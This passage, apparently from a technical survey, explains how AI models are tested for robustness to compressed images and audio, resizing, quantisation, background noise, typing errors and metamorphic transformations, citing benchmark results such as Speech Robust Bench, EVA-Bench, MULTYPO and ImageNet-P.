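Zhang, Xu and colleagues also asked how much of the loss was unavoidable. They split it into two parts:

$$\underbrace{L(X,\theta)-L(\hat X,\theta)}_{\text{total loss}}=\underbrace{L(X,\theta)-L(\hat X,\theta^*)}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{L(\hat X,\theta^*)-L(\hat X,\theta)}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

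Retraining a model on compressed images shows how much of its drop in test score is recoverable. On POPE, a test of whether a named object is in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.2 on the original images and 49.9 on JPEG versions. Retraining raised the second score to 79.4, recovering 29.5 of the 36.3 points lost, so most of the information the model needed was still in the files. On SEEDBench, retraining recovered only 3.8 of the 13.3 points lost. The best possible retraining might recover more, so the unrecovered points are an upper limit on the loss caused by information the codec destroyed.

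### Can a quality score replace the test?

Running a model on every codec and setting takes time, and it would be convenient if a standard image-quality score could predict the result. One of the oldest is PSNR, which compares a damaged image with its original:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. For the striped block it is 6.75, which gives a PSNR of 39.8 decibels (dB). This normally indicates high quality, but the stripes have disappeared completely.

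Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, compared image quality scores with the behaviour of 75 vision models on 2.5 million degraded images. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For image classification, the correlation with model performance was 0.24 for PSNR, 0.30 for SSIM (which compares local structure) and 0.39 for DISTS (which compares features from a neural network). For object detection, the figures were 0.32, 0.44 and 0.53. A predictor trained on the vision models' own results reached 0.70 for classification and 0.81 for detection. The images include blur, snow and other damage, so these scores might do better at ranking settings of a single codec.

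Which image-quality metric works best also depends on the task. In experiments by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, PSNR tracked text-reading performance relatively well, whereas DISTS or a similar perceptual metric did better on several broader tests. Small pixel errors matter more for reading letters than for recognising a dog, which may explain the difference.

### Seven neural codecs on African speech

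Okocha and Grant published a similar comparison for sound, *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, in October 2026. They ran seven neural codecs at various settings on recordings of African names, conversations in African-accented English and speech in Nigerian languages.

For the conversations, they gave the results to Whisper-large-v3, a speech recogniser, and measured its word error rate (WER). This is the number of inserted, missing and wrong words divided by the length of the correct transcript. They also tested whether a speaker-verification program could still tell if two recordings came from the same person. Its equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right speaker. Whisper's WER on the uncompressed conversations was 17.3%. These are some of the results after compression:

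| Codec and setting | WER (%) | EER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAC, 16 kbps | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| EnCodec, 3 kbps | 37.3 | 2.0 |
| FocalCodec, 12.5 Hz | 57.0 | 10.6 |
| WavTokenizer, S-600 | 68.5 | 16.1 |
| SemantiCodec, 0.31 kbps | 76.2 | 3.6 |

Every codec raised the word error rate (WER). SemantiCodec's lowest setting badly distorted the words but kept the speakers fairly distinct, so a codec may suit one task but not another. The equal error rate (EER) also depends on the speaker verification program, and an older program gave WavTokenizer S-600 an EER of only 2.4%.

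The size of the loss is uncertain even for the better codecs. DAC at 8 kbps had a WER of 29.7% in the main comparison but 21.2% in a separate experiment that also used 49 conversations, so it added between 4 and 12 percentage points to the WER for uncompressed speech. In the separate experiment, fine-tuning about 1% of the codec's parameters on African-accented speech lowered the WER to 17.8%, close to the uncompressed figure. Okocha and Grant did not test speech from elsewhere, so their results don't show whether compression reduces recognition accuracy more for African speakers than for others.

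Two of the quality scores, UTMOS and NISQA, use neural networks to predict how listeners would rate a recording. They predicted WER poorly, with absolute rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.43. For example, NISQA ranked WavTokenizer S-600 first on the conversations, but it ranked 28th by WER. The correlation was 0.74 for ViSQOL, which compares the sound's structure with the original, and 0.72 for STOI, which measures intelligibility. Error in the pitch of the voice had the highest correlation, 0.85, but this was based on fewer codec settings.

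This is likely because UTMOS and NISQA rate the output alone, so clean-sounding speech with the wrong words can score well. ViSQOL is also meant to reflect human perception, so the result is not evidence against perceptual scores in general. But even ViSQOL is useful here only for ranking codecs, since its average of 4.87 out of 5 on the compressed conversations does not show how many words Whisper got wrong.

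Background noise complicates the choice of codec. Developers train most neural codecs mainly on clean speech, according to Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*. When Tseng and Harwath added noise before compression, DAC held up best at its highest bitrate, but EnCodec did better in most conditions at 3 kbps. A speech test should therefore add noise before compression and run the codec at the bitrate it will have in real use. Some tests of voice agents also imitate the losses that phone calls introduce.

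### Files compressed more than once

A camera, an editing program and a social network may each apply JPEG compression to the same photograph. For *TrueFake* (2025), researchers shared 60,000 images on each of three networks, Facebook, X and Telegram. X and Telegram used consistent JPEG settings, while Facebook varied them from image to image. All three resized some images.

Repeating JPEG compression with the same settings does little extra damage. Compressing the rebuilt striped block again with the same table stores −7 and −6 as before, so the pixels stay the same. Cropping or resizing the picture between rounds usually shifts the block boundaries, so the second round adds new rounding errors.

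Neural codecs are less stable than JPEG under repeated compression. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) found that repeated JPEG compression barely changed PSNR, particularly in small files, whereas the neural codec JPEG AI lost PSNR at every bitrate tested. In *Your Codec, Your Generator* (2026), 50 rounds of compression with the neural codec ELIC lowered the average PSNR of 1,000 face images from 34.9 to 31.1 dB. With a generative decoder added, the average fell from 32.7 to 24.9 dB. PSNR is a weak guide to model performance, so a tester who expects recompressed files should run the model on some.

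### Resizing in training and in use

Many vision models take images of a fixed size, so software has to shrink, stretch or crop each picture first. Different resizing methods can produce different images. If a row of alternating black and white pixels has to shrink by half, a program that keeps every other pixel may return solid black, while one that averages neighbouring pixels returns grey.

A model can lose accuracy if the finished product opens or resizes images differently from the software used in training. *SysNoise* (2023) reports such drops, including from changing the program that opens JPEG files. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) shows that two popular image libraries, Pillow and OpenCV, can give different results for nominally the same resizing method. The effect on accuracy is often small, and Ramos and colleagues found that the type of resizing mostly made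 no significant difference to classification.

Larger mistakes in preparing the image reduce accuracy more. In *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out a step that crops the picture to its centre changed accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes models that measure a baby's head in ultrasound images. On images from a cheap handheld probe, their average error was 49.5 mm when software squeezed each image into the required shape, and 16.6 mm when it kept the proportions and filled the spare space with a border. Squeezing flattened the heads, and the models underestimated the circumference of every one. Even with the best preparation, the error was still about seven times as large as on hospital images, so squeezing was not the main reason the models did badly on the cheap probe.

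*VLM-RobustBench* found that enlarging a picture was among the most damaging changes for vision-language models, and that mild glass blur did more harm than strong JPEG compression.

### Compressed models

Developers compress models as well as inputs. Quantising a model means rounding the numbers it learned in training, for example from 16 bits each to 4, so that it needs less memory. This leaves the input unchanged but alters the model slightly. The original and quantised versions may therefore give the same answer for a clean image but different answers for a damaged one.

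*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, March 2026) compared a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model at 16 bits. The test used 100 images that both models had answered correctly. After moderate blurring, each model got three wrong. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the models differ in size, precision and design.

A follow-up compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the same Qwen model before and after blurring the images. The 4-bit version fell from 100% to 97%, while the 16-bit version scored 97% both times. Erol takes this as a sign that quantisation makes the model more sensitive to blur, but the evidence is very weak. The 4-bit version started at 100% only because he had picked images it answered correctly, and both versions scored the same after the blur. The experiment also used only one kind of corruption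 at one strength.

This leaves open how much quantisation matters for damaged inputs, so a developer can't assume that robustness results for the full model apply to the quantised one. Similar accuracy isn't a good reason to swap in a smaller model either. SmolVLM2 matched the 4-bit Qwen at describing photographs, by a lenient measure. But when Erol asked whether it was true that a picture did not show an object that was in fact there, SmolVLM2 wrongly said yes every time on one set of photographs, compared with 14% of the time for Qwen. The model to test is the one users will get, at its final precision and with the codec and resizing code it will use in deployment.

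## Noise in speech and typing errors in text

Background noise and echo enter a recording at the microphone, before a codec degrades it, and typing errors enter a text as someone writes it. Testers simulate all of these in software, as they do fog in photographs, and keep the original label. In speech recognition, the label remains correct because it is a transcript of what the speaker said, which noise cannot change. But a typing error changes the text that the model has to answer, so the original label may no longer be right.

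### Measuring noise, echo and mistakes

Testers give the strength of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $P$ is average power. If the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, the SNR is 10 × 2 = 20 dB. An SNR of 15 dB means that the speech has $10^{1.5}$, or about 32, times the power of the noise. A lower SNR means a noisier recording, and at 0 dB the speech and noise have equal power. If a voice and a recording of a café have equal power, multiplying the café's sound wave by 0.32 cuts its power to a tenth, and mixing it with the voice gives an SNR of 10 dB.

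Two recordings with the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can differ a lot. A steady hum covers every word a little, while a slammed door with the same average power may wipe out one word and leave the rest clear. SNR is also a common scale for comparing people and machines. The speech reception threshold, which audiologists use, is the SNR at which a listener gets half the words right. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) used this threshold to compare Whisper with human listeners.

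Reverberation is sound that bounces off a room's walls and reaches the microphone slightly late, so each syllable runs into the next. The usual measure is RT60, the time the sound's energy takes to fall by 60 dB, to a millionth of its starting value. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, simulated rooms with RT60s of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. They tested distance separately by keeping the room the same and placing the simulated microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres from the speaker. Further away, the direct sound is weaker and the reflections can drown it out.

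Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the correct transcript is "please cancel my flight to Boston on Friday" and the recogniser outputs "please cancel my flight to Austin Friday morning", one word is wrong ("Austin"), one is missing ("on") and one is extra ("morning"). Three errors in an eight-word transcript give a WER of 37.5%. All errors count equally, so the wrong city adds no more to the WER than the harmless missing "on". Because extra words count, WER can exceed 100%.

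### Speech Robust Bench

Speech recognition had many separate noise tests but no common one, so developers often tested on different data. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) combines 114 scenarios in one benchmark. Some use real recordings of difficult speech, including accented English and Spanish, as well as dinner parties and meetings recorded by microphones near the speakers and across the room.

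Programs produce the other scenarios, mostly from clean audiobooks and TED talks. The programs add noise, music, other voices or echo, change the speed or pitch, or filter out some frequencies. Computer-generated voices also read out the transcripts. The street and household noises are real recordings mixed in artificially. These scenarios also include adversarial attacks. Most of the simulated changes have four severity levels, but the paper gives the noise levels as 10 to 40 dB in the main text and 0 to 30 dB in the table of settings.

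The basic score is WER degradation, the WER in a scenario minus the WER on clean speech:

$$\text{WERD}=\text{WER}(\text{scenario})-\text{WER}(\text{clean})$$

For simulated damage, the clean speech is the original recording. Recordings of dinner parties have no clean version, so Shah and colleagues compare them with audiobooks. The difference therefore includes the effects of casual speech and different speakers, as well as noise and distance.

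To average over scenarios, they divide each rise in WER by an estimate of how much the scenario lowers speech quality. This gives errors on mildly damaged recordings more weight, much as dividing by AlexNet's errors does on ImageNet-C. The estimate comes from two programs that predict human ratings, DNSMOS and PESQ, rescaled to average 50. Household and street sounds lower quality by about 26 at 30 dB and about 73 at 0 dB. A 5-point rise in WER then gives normalised scores of 5/0.26 ≈ 19 and 5/0.73 ≈ 7.

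The two programs' scores sometimes differ widely. For speech slowed to 87.5% of normal speed, the quality loss is about 18 by DNSMOS and about 86 by PESQ. PESQ compares the altered recording with the original, which probably explains why a change of timing scores so poorly. Normalising with DNSMOS alone would multiply the errors on slowed speech by 5.7, compared with 1.2 for PESQ alone. Raw degradations are therefore a useful check on the normalised ones.

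These are some of the English results, and lower is better in every column. The noise, room echo, distant microphone and overall average columns are normalised, while the attack column is in percentage points.

| Model | Clean WER (%) | Noise | Room echo | Distant microphone | Average | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 40.9 | 13.0 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 15.0 | 69.1 |
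| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 45.7 | 17.5 | 61.7 |
| Whisper base | 9.6 | 8.7 | 17.9 | 63.9 | 33.6 | 88.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 19.0 | 37.3 | 77.3 | 42.4 | 31.1 |

Whisper large-v2 was the most robust on average, although Parakeet and Canary made fewer mistakes on clean speech. Canary topped the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, but came fifth here, mainly because it handled echo and changes in speed and pitch poorly. A model that has learned a benchmark's transcripts can also get misleadingly good scores on clean speech. Larger models tended to be more robust, while the amount of training data made little difference. wav2vec 2.0 had the worst average in the table but resisted attacks best, so, as with images, robustness to corruption is a poor predictor of robustness to attacks.

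Differences between languages depended on the type of damage. Whisper large-v2 had a worse normalised score in Spanish than in English for noise (12.3 against 3.1) and for computer-generated voices (24.6 against 4.4), but a better one for accents (6.8 against 11.2). On accented Spanish, Canary's WER rose by 205 percentage points, or 700 after normalisation. Wrong and missing words together cannot exceed the length of the correct transcript, so Canary must have added many words that nobody said. This one result raised its Spanish average from about 24 to 120.

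Shah and colleagues also compared the WERs of men and women. On average, the models did worse for women on the English and Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on the TED talks, the accented speech and one set of meetings. But the test sets contain few speakers. The English audiobooks have 40, and the TED talks have ten men and six women. A few unclear speakers could produce a gap in either direction, so these results don't establish a general bias against either group.

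### Newer speech systems

Tay and colleagues tested seven newer systems on their benchmark, WildASR, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They damaged real speech, both sentences read aloud and conversations. The table gives the average error rates of the seven systems, in percent. The Japanese rates are based on wrong characters instead of wrong words.

| Condition | English, read | English, conversation | Japanese, read | Japanese, conversation |
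|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 19.9 | 5.1 | 19.7 |
| Reverberation | 9.5 | 31.9 | 15.5 | 45.3 |
| Distant microphone | 15.8 | 26.0 | 13.5 | 33.7 |
| Landline codec | 10.4 | 20.5 | 6.7 | 29.1 |
| Mobile codec | 5.2 | 22.9 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| Clipping | 15.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 52.0 |
| Gaps filled with noise | 6.7 | 87.6 | 10.0 | 138.7 |

Clipping is the harsh distortion that occurs when a sound is too loud for the recording equipment. The phone codecs are the standard ones for landlines and older mobile networks, and they are much simpler than neural audio codecs.

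The choice of clean speech affects the error rate as much as most types of corruption do. The error rate is about 16 points higher for clean conversation than for clean read English, while reverberation adds 5 points for read English and 12 for conversation. A benchmark built only on audiobooks would therefore underestimate the error rate of a recogniser meant for phone calls.

For the test in the last row, Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. The bursts left every word intact, but the error rate for English conversation more than quadrupled, and for Japanese it passed 100%, which is only possible if systems add text. For Chinese conversation, it rose by only 10 percentage points. Tay and colleagues report that the systems often produced plausible sentences that nobody had spoken. These error rates are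 averages across systems, so one or two systems writing pages of invented text could account for much of the increase in English and Japanese.

### Live calls with voice agents

A voice agent acts on what a caller says, so a transcription error can lead it to cancel a flight by mistake. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in live spoken conversations. A program plays the caller, with a goal, a personality and a synthetic voice. The 213 scenarios cover airline customer service, human resources in healthcare, and IT support. After each call, another program checks whether the agent has left the company's database exactly as it should be. Separate scores cover the caller's experience, including whether the agent speaks at the right moment.

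To make the caller harder to understand, the testers can add one of eight background noises (at 15 dB by default), give the caller a French, Indian, Spanish or Chinese accent, or imitate a bad connection with compression, lost data packets and changes in volume. The published comparison used only coffee-shop noise, a French accent and the two together, on 90 of the scenarios with three calls each.

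The results depended on how the agents worked. Seven were cascades, in which a speech recogniser passes a transcript to a language model and a third program speaks the reply. The accent and the noise each lowered the share of tasks they completed by an average of 10 percentage points, and together they lowered it by about 18. Three other agents processed the sound directly, without a separate transcript. Their task completion barely changed with the accent alone and fell by about 5 points with both. Noise did make them worse to talk to, partly because it disrupted their timing.

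Agents with the same design can differ widely in robustness, however. With accent and noise together, task completion fell by 31 points for a cascade built on the recogniser Nova-3 and the language model GPT-5.4, but by only 4.5 points for one built on Scribe and Gemini 3 Flash. The three direct-audio agents tested are also too few to represent all such systems. The accented caller had a different voice from the ordinary one, so some of the effect attributed to the accent may come from the voice.

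Cascades that correctly transcribed less than 70% of names, dates and codes completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the others. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that one wrong character in a confirmation code hardly affects word error rate but makes the code useless for finding a booking. Speech tests for agents therefore need a separate score for names, dates and codes.

### Making typing errors with a keyboard map

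*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MULTYPO, a program that imitates typing errors on physical keyboards in 12 languages, each with its own keyboard layout.

The tester sets a typo rate. At 10%, a text of 50 words gets five typos. The program then picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. Next it picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, and the last letter is twice as likely as the second. Finally, it makes one of four changes, shown here on the word "flight":

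| Change | Probability | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 28.25% | Use the key to the left or right | flighy |
| Deletion | 28.25% | Leave out a letter | fliht |
| Transposition | 28.25% | Swap neighbouring letters typed by different hands | flihgt |
| Insertion | 15.25% | Add a neighbouring key after the right one | flighty |

Each time the program adds a typo to a word, it halves that word's chance of getting another, which spreads the typos out. The last example also shows that a typo can produce another real word.

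To test whether the typos looked realistic, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences as natural or unnatural. MULTYPO had added typos to half of the sentences, and a simpler program that made the same four changes but ignored the keyboard had added typos to the rest. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of MULTYPO's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the simpler program's. MULTYPO did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages, all except Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the simpler program 6.6.

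The keyboard rules evidently help, but people still rejected a third of the English sentences and more than half of the Tamil ones. Sentences with higher typo rates looked less natural, and two thirds of the test sentences had rates of 40% or 70%. The experiment included no sentences with genuine typos for comparison, so it's hard to say how high a realistic program should score.

### What typos do to language models

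Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open language models: nine basic models and a version of each trained to follow instructions. The basic models were Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, and OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion. The researchers added typos to the questions and passages but not the instructions.

The table gives scores for the instruction-trained Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The last two columns use the simpler program and a collection of real Wikipedia corrections.

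| Task | MULTYPO, 10% | MULTYPO, 40% | MULTYPO, 70% | Simpler program, 70% | Wikipedia, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 56.2 | 52.7 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 30.5 |
| School mathematics | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 12.0 | 16.4 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

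Based on results across the models, Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos harm performance more in mathematics than in natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). For example, the Qwen models' average score in mathematics fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at a 70% typo rate, while their score in natural language inference hardly changed at a 10% typo rate.

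The first task has three possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 33, which complicates the comparison. Gemma's margin over guessing on that task fell by more than half, from 22.5 points at the 10% rate to 9.9 points at the 70% rate. In mathematics, where guessing gains almost nothing, it lost 28% of its score. For this model at least, the first task looks robust partly because guessing limits how far the score can fall.

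Larger models tolerated typos better in two of the three families. At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest instruction-trained Gemma lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. For OLMo, the loss fell from 9.5% in the smallest model to 4.3% in the largest. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. Neither instruction training nor adding worked examples to the prompt made models less sensitive to typos, though instruction training did raise scores.

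The effect of typos also depended on the language. At the 10% typo rate, the Gemma models' average score in English rose slightly, from 56.4 to 57.5, while their Russian score fell by 11.9%. The Qwen models' Bengali score fell by 17.5%. The pattern was similar on 60 harder mathematics problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American competition, where the Qwen models generally did worse as typos increased, especially in Russian and Bengali.

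None of these models has more than 13 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the leading models' performance would drop. Some older evidence suggests that large models cope well. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) cites work in which GPT-4 could still make sense of badly scrambled text.

### When one character changes the answer

Most misspelt words stay readable because few other words would fit. Sperduti and Moreo measured this by ignoring the order of the letters inside each word, so that "form" and "from" become identical. In a British collection of texts with about 1.09 million distinct words, only 1,372, or roughly 0.12%, could then be confused with another word. They then removed such words from 2.55 million sentences and had BERT, a small language model from 2018, choose between the candidates, which it did correctly 96.6% of the time.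 The rest of each sentence was clean, so the task would be harder in a text full of errors.

Context gives numbers much less protection from typing errors than it gives ordinary words. If somebody types 16 instead of 15, the result is another valid number, and usually nothing in the sentence shows that it is wrong. Names can fail in the same way, as when a missing letter turns Maria into Mara. Noisy speech usually keeps its meaning because a listener can work out a half-heard word from the others, but spoken digits and codes are as fragile as written ones. For a tester, the speaker's words remain the correct transcript however loud the background noise is, whereas a model given mistyped text receives only the damaged version.

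Errors from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text, are especially risky here. OCR tends to confuse characters that look alike, such as 0 and O, 5 and S, or "rn" and "m". MULTYPO is a poor substitute for real OCR errors because it swaps adjacent keys and never changes numbers or the first letter of a word. For a system that reads scanned invoices, a better test is to degrade images of invoices and run them through the OCR program the system will use.

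MULTYPO deliberately adds no typos to numbers. It skips any word that matches or contains an entry on a list of number expressions, which includes digits and words such as "three" and "million". Suppose a question asks for the price of 15 apples at 2 dollars each. If a typo turns 15 into 16, the right answer becomes 32, but the answer key still lists 30, so the test would mark a correct calculation as a mistake. Zhao and colleagues accept slightly less realistic typos to avoid this.

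MULTYPO leaves numbers unchanged, which may also explain part of the gap in mathematics, where Gemma scored 38.8 with MULTYPO's typos at the 70% rate, 12.0 with the simpler program's and 16.4 with the Wikipedia corrections. If the other two methods altered numbers, the answer key would be wrong for some questions. The simpler program may have spared numbers too, since its description mentions only the missing keyboard rules. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because they have seen similar ones in training. The low score with real Wikipedia corrections does not fit that explanation very well, though some of those corrections replace a word with one of a different meaning.

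Because the rule keeps typos out of any word that contains a number expression, the test leaves out some of the most damaging typos people make. A banking assistant may understand every misspelt word and still send 510 dollars instead of 150 if the user swaps two digits. The rule also protects words that would have been safe to damage, since "thrre" almost certainly means "three". If the list of number expressions includes "one" and "ten", the rule also protects "money" and "often".

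A tester can keep the exemption for the main score and put damaged numbers in a separate set with its own answer key. In the apples example, the new answer is 32. If the question also gives the total as 30 dollars, the numbers contradict each other, and the best response is to point that out.

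## Transformations that should leave the answer unchanged or change it predictably

If a question about apples at 2 dollars each changes from 15 apples to 16, the total should rise by 2 dollars. A tester can give a model both questions and check the difference between its answers without knowing either correct total. This is metamorphic testing, and the rule that links the two answers is called a metamorphic relation. Another such relation is that adding fog to a photograph should leave its label unchanged. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, who proposed it to get around the oracle problem.

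### Testing without an answer key

Suppose a tester has a program that calculates sines but no trusted values to compare it with. For any angle $x$ in radians,

$$\sin(\pi - x) = \sin(x)$$

so the program should return the same number for $x$ and $\pi - x$. The tester runs it on 1.2 (the source input) and on $\pi - 1.2$, or about 1.94 (the follow-up input). If it returns 0.932 for one and 0.917 for the other, at least one answer is wrong, though the test does not reveal which. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, use a different identity, $\sin(\pi + x) = -\sin(x)$, under which the output must change sign.

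A program that returns 0 for every angle passes both tests, and so does one that returns twice the correct sine. Checking a single known value, $\sin(\pi/2) = 1$, would reveal that both programs are wrong, so even a few labelled examples can catch errors that metamorphic tests miss.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as

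$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

where $f$ is the program or model and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are its inputs. If the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds between the inputs, $\mathcal{R}_o$ must hold between the outputs. For an image classifier, $\mathcal{R}_i$ might be "$x_2$ is the mirror image of $x_1$" and $\mathcal{R}_o$ "the two labels are equal". Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, show a publicly distributed classifier breaking this relation. It correctly labelled a photograph of a white shark, but labelled the mirror image a washbasin.

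The tester needs no label for the photograph, because mirroring a shark, or almost anything else, does not turn it into a different kind of object. Terragni points out that a tester defines a relation once and can then apply it to millions of inputs, whereas labelling costs money for every input. This is especially useful for a new product whose users ask questions that no existing benchmark covers.

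### Answers that should change

When a tester mirrors a picture left to right, an object detector should give each object the same label but move the object's box. In a picture $W$ pixels wide, a box that runs from column $a$ to column $b$ should then run from $W-b$ to $W-a$. If the picture is 640 pixels wide, a box around a pedestrian from 100 to 180 should move to between 460 and 540. A detector whose output stays the same has failed this test.

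Other relations give only the direction of the change. Ahuja and colleagues suggest adding an object to a picture without covering anything, after which the detector should find more objects. Tian and colleagues required an image classifier's prediction to become clearly different when they removed the main object from a photograph, and to stay similar when they replaced the background. By their scoring, over 5.3% of the classifiers' correct predictions (those with the right label among the model's top five) depended on something other than the object.

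Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. Most require an equivalent answer, for example after a paraphrase, but some require a different or opposite one. If a text describes two people as married, swapping their names should leave the relation between them unchanged, whereas swapping a parent with a child should reverse it. The language models in the study failed 6% of tests of the symmetrical relation and 80% of tests of the asymmetrical one. A model that ignores the order of the names would pass every marriage test but fail every parent test, so a tester who used only relations that require the same answer would miss the problem. The models' answers to almost nine in ten of the original questions were also wrong according to the answer key, so they may just have been bad at this task.

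*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a follow-up question can depend on the model's first answer. If a model answers "Shakespeare" when asked who wrote *Hamlet*, the tester can then ask whether Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and expect a yes.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

Prediction consistency is the share of inputs for which a model gives the same answer before and after a change. The remaining share is the flip rate. Both can be computed without labels, but they don't measure whether the answers are right.

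Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about images from SEEDBench. They did have labels, so they could count what happened to right and wrong answers. These are the counts for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, when they resized or rotated the images:

| Before | After | Same answer? | Resized | Rotated |
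|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | 2,059 | 3,918 |
| Right | Wrong | No | 95 | 390 |
| Wrong | Right | No | 106 | 262 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Sometimes | 1,233 | 2,416 |

Resizing raised accuracy slightly, from 61.7% to 62.0%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it had no real effect. But it changed 7.9% of the answers. *TIVS* (2026) gives the arithmetic behind this:

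$$M\,(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) = n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}} - n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of questions and $A$ is accuracy. With 106 gains and 95 losses, the net gain is only 11 answers out of 3,493. The flip rate counts both the gains and the losses, plus roughly 75 cases where the model changed one wrong answer to another.

If a transformation leaves the right answers unchanged, a model's accuracy cannot fall by more than its flip rate, the share of its answers that change, because the model can lose a right answer only by changing it. For example, if a model has 90% accuracy on a labelled sample and changes 4% of its answers after such a transformation, its accuracy on the transformed sample is at least 86%. However, a low flip rate does not guarantee that the original answers were right.

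Cho and colleagues ran 36 of their relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a smaller open model, in about 561,000 tests. The models broke the relation in 18% of tests on average. In about 27%, they satisfied the relation although their original answer was wrong according to the answer key. Some of those answers were probably acceptable, because one of the four tasks, naming how two people or things are related, often has several right answers. On the other three tasks, the models satisfied the relation with a wrong original answer in 13% to 23% of tests. In about 11% of all tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, a problem that checking only the original answers would have missed.

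Consistency is still evidence of correctness for a given question. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of the questions in one benchmark correctly. Its answer stayed the same through every change to the image, wording and language for 43% of the questions, and 91% of those answers were correct. The consistency of small open models also helped to predict which questions Gemini 2.0 Flash would get right. At 92% precision, these predictions identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence. A product could therefore send questions with unstable answers to a person, although 9% of the answers that never changed were also wrong.

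### ImageNet-P

Each test item in ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released with ImageNet-C in 2019, is a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames made from one ImageNet photograph. The ten kinds of change are two kinds of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture moves sideways by one pixel per frame.

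The score is the flip probability, the chance that the predicted label changes from one frame to the next:

$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

Each kind of change has $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, so each sequence has $n-1$ steps between consecutive frames. The label changes at $k_1$ of these steps in the first sequence, $k_2$ in the second, and so on. If the labels for five frames are cat, cat, dog, dog, cat, the label changes at two of the four steps, so the flip probability is 50%.

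ResNet-18, a standard classifier that was already small in 2019, had a flip probability of 15.6% on the scale sequences. Over 30 steps, its label changed between four and five times on average, although the picture barely changes from one frame to the next. On translation sequences its flip probability was about 7%. ResNet-50 did better on all ten kinds of change.

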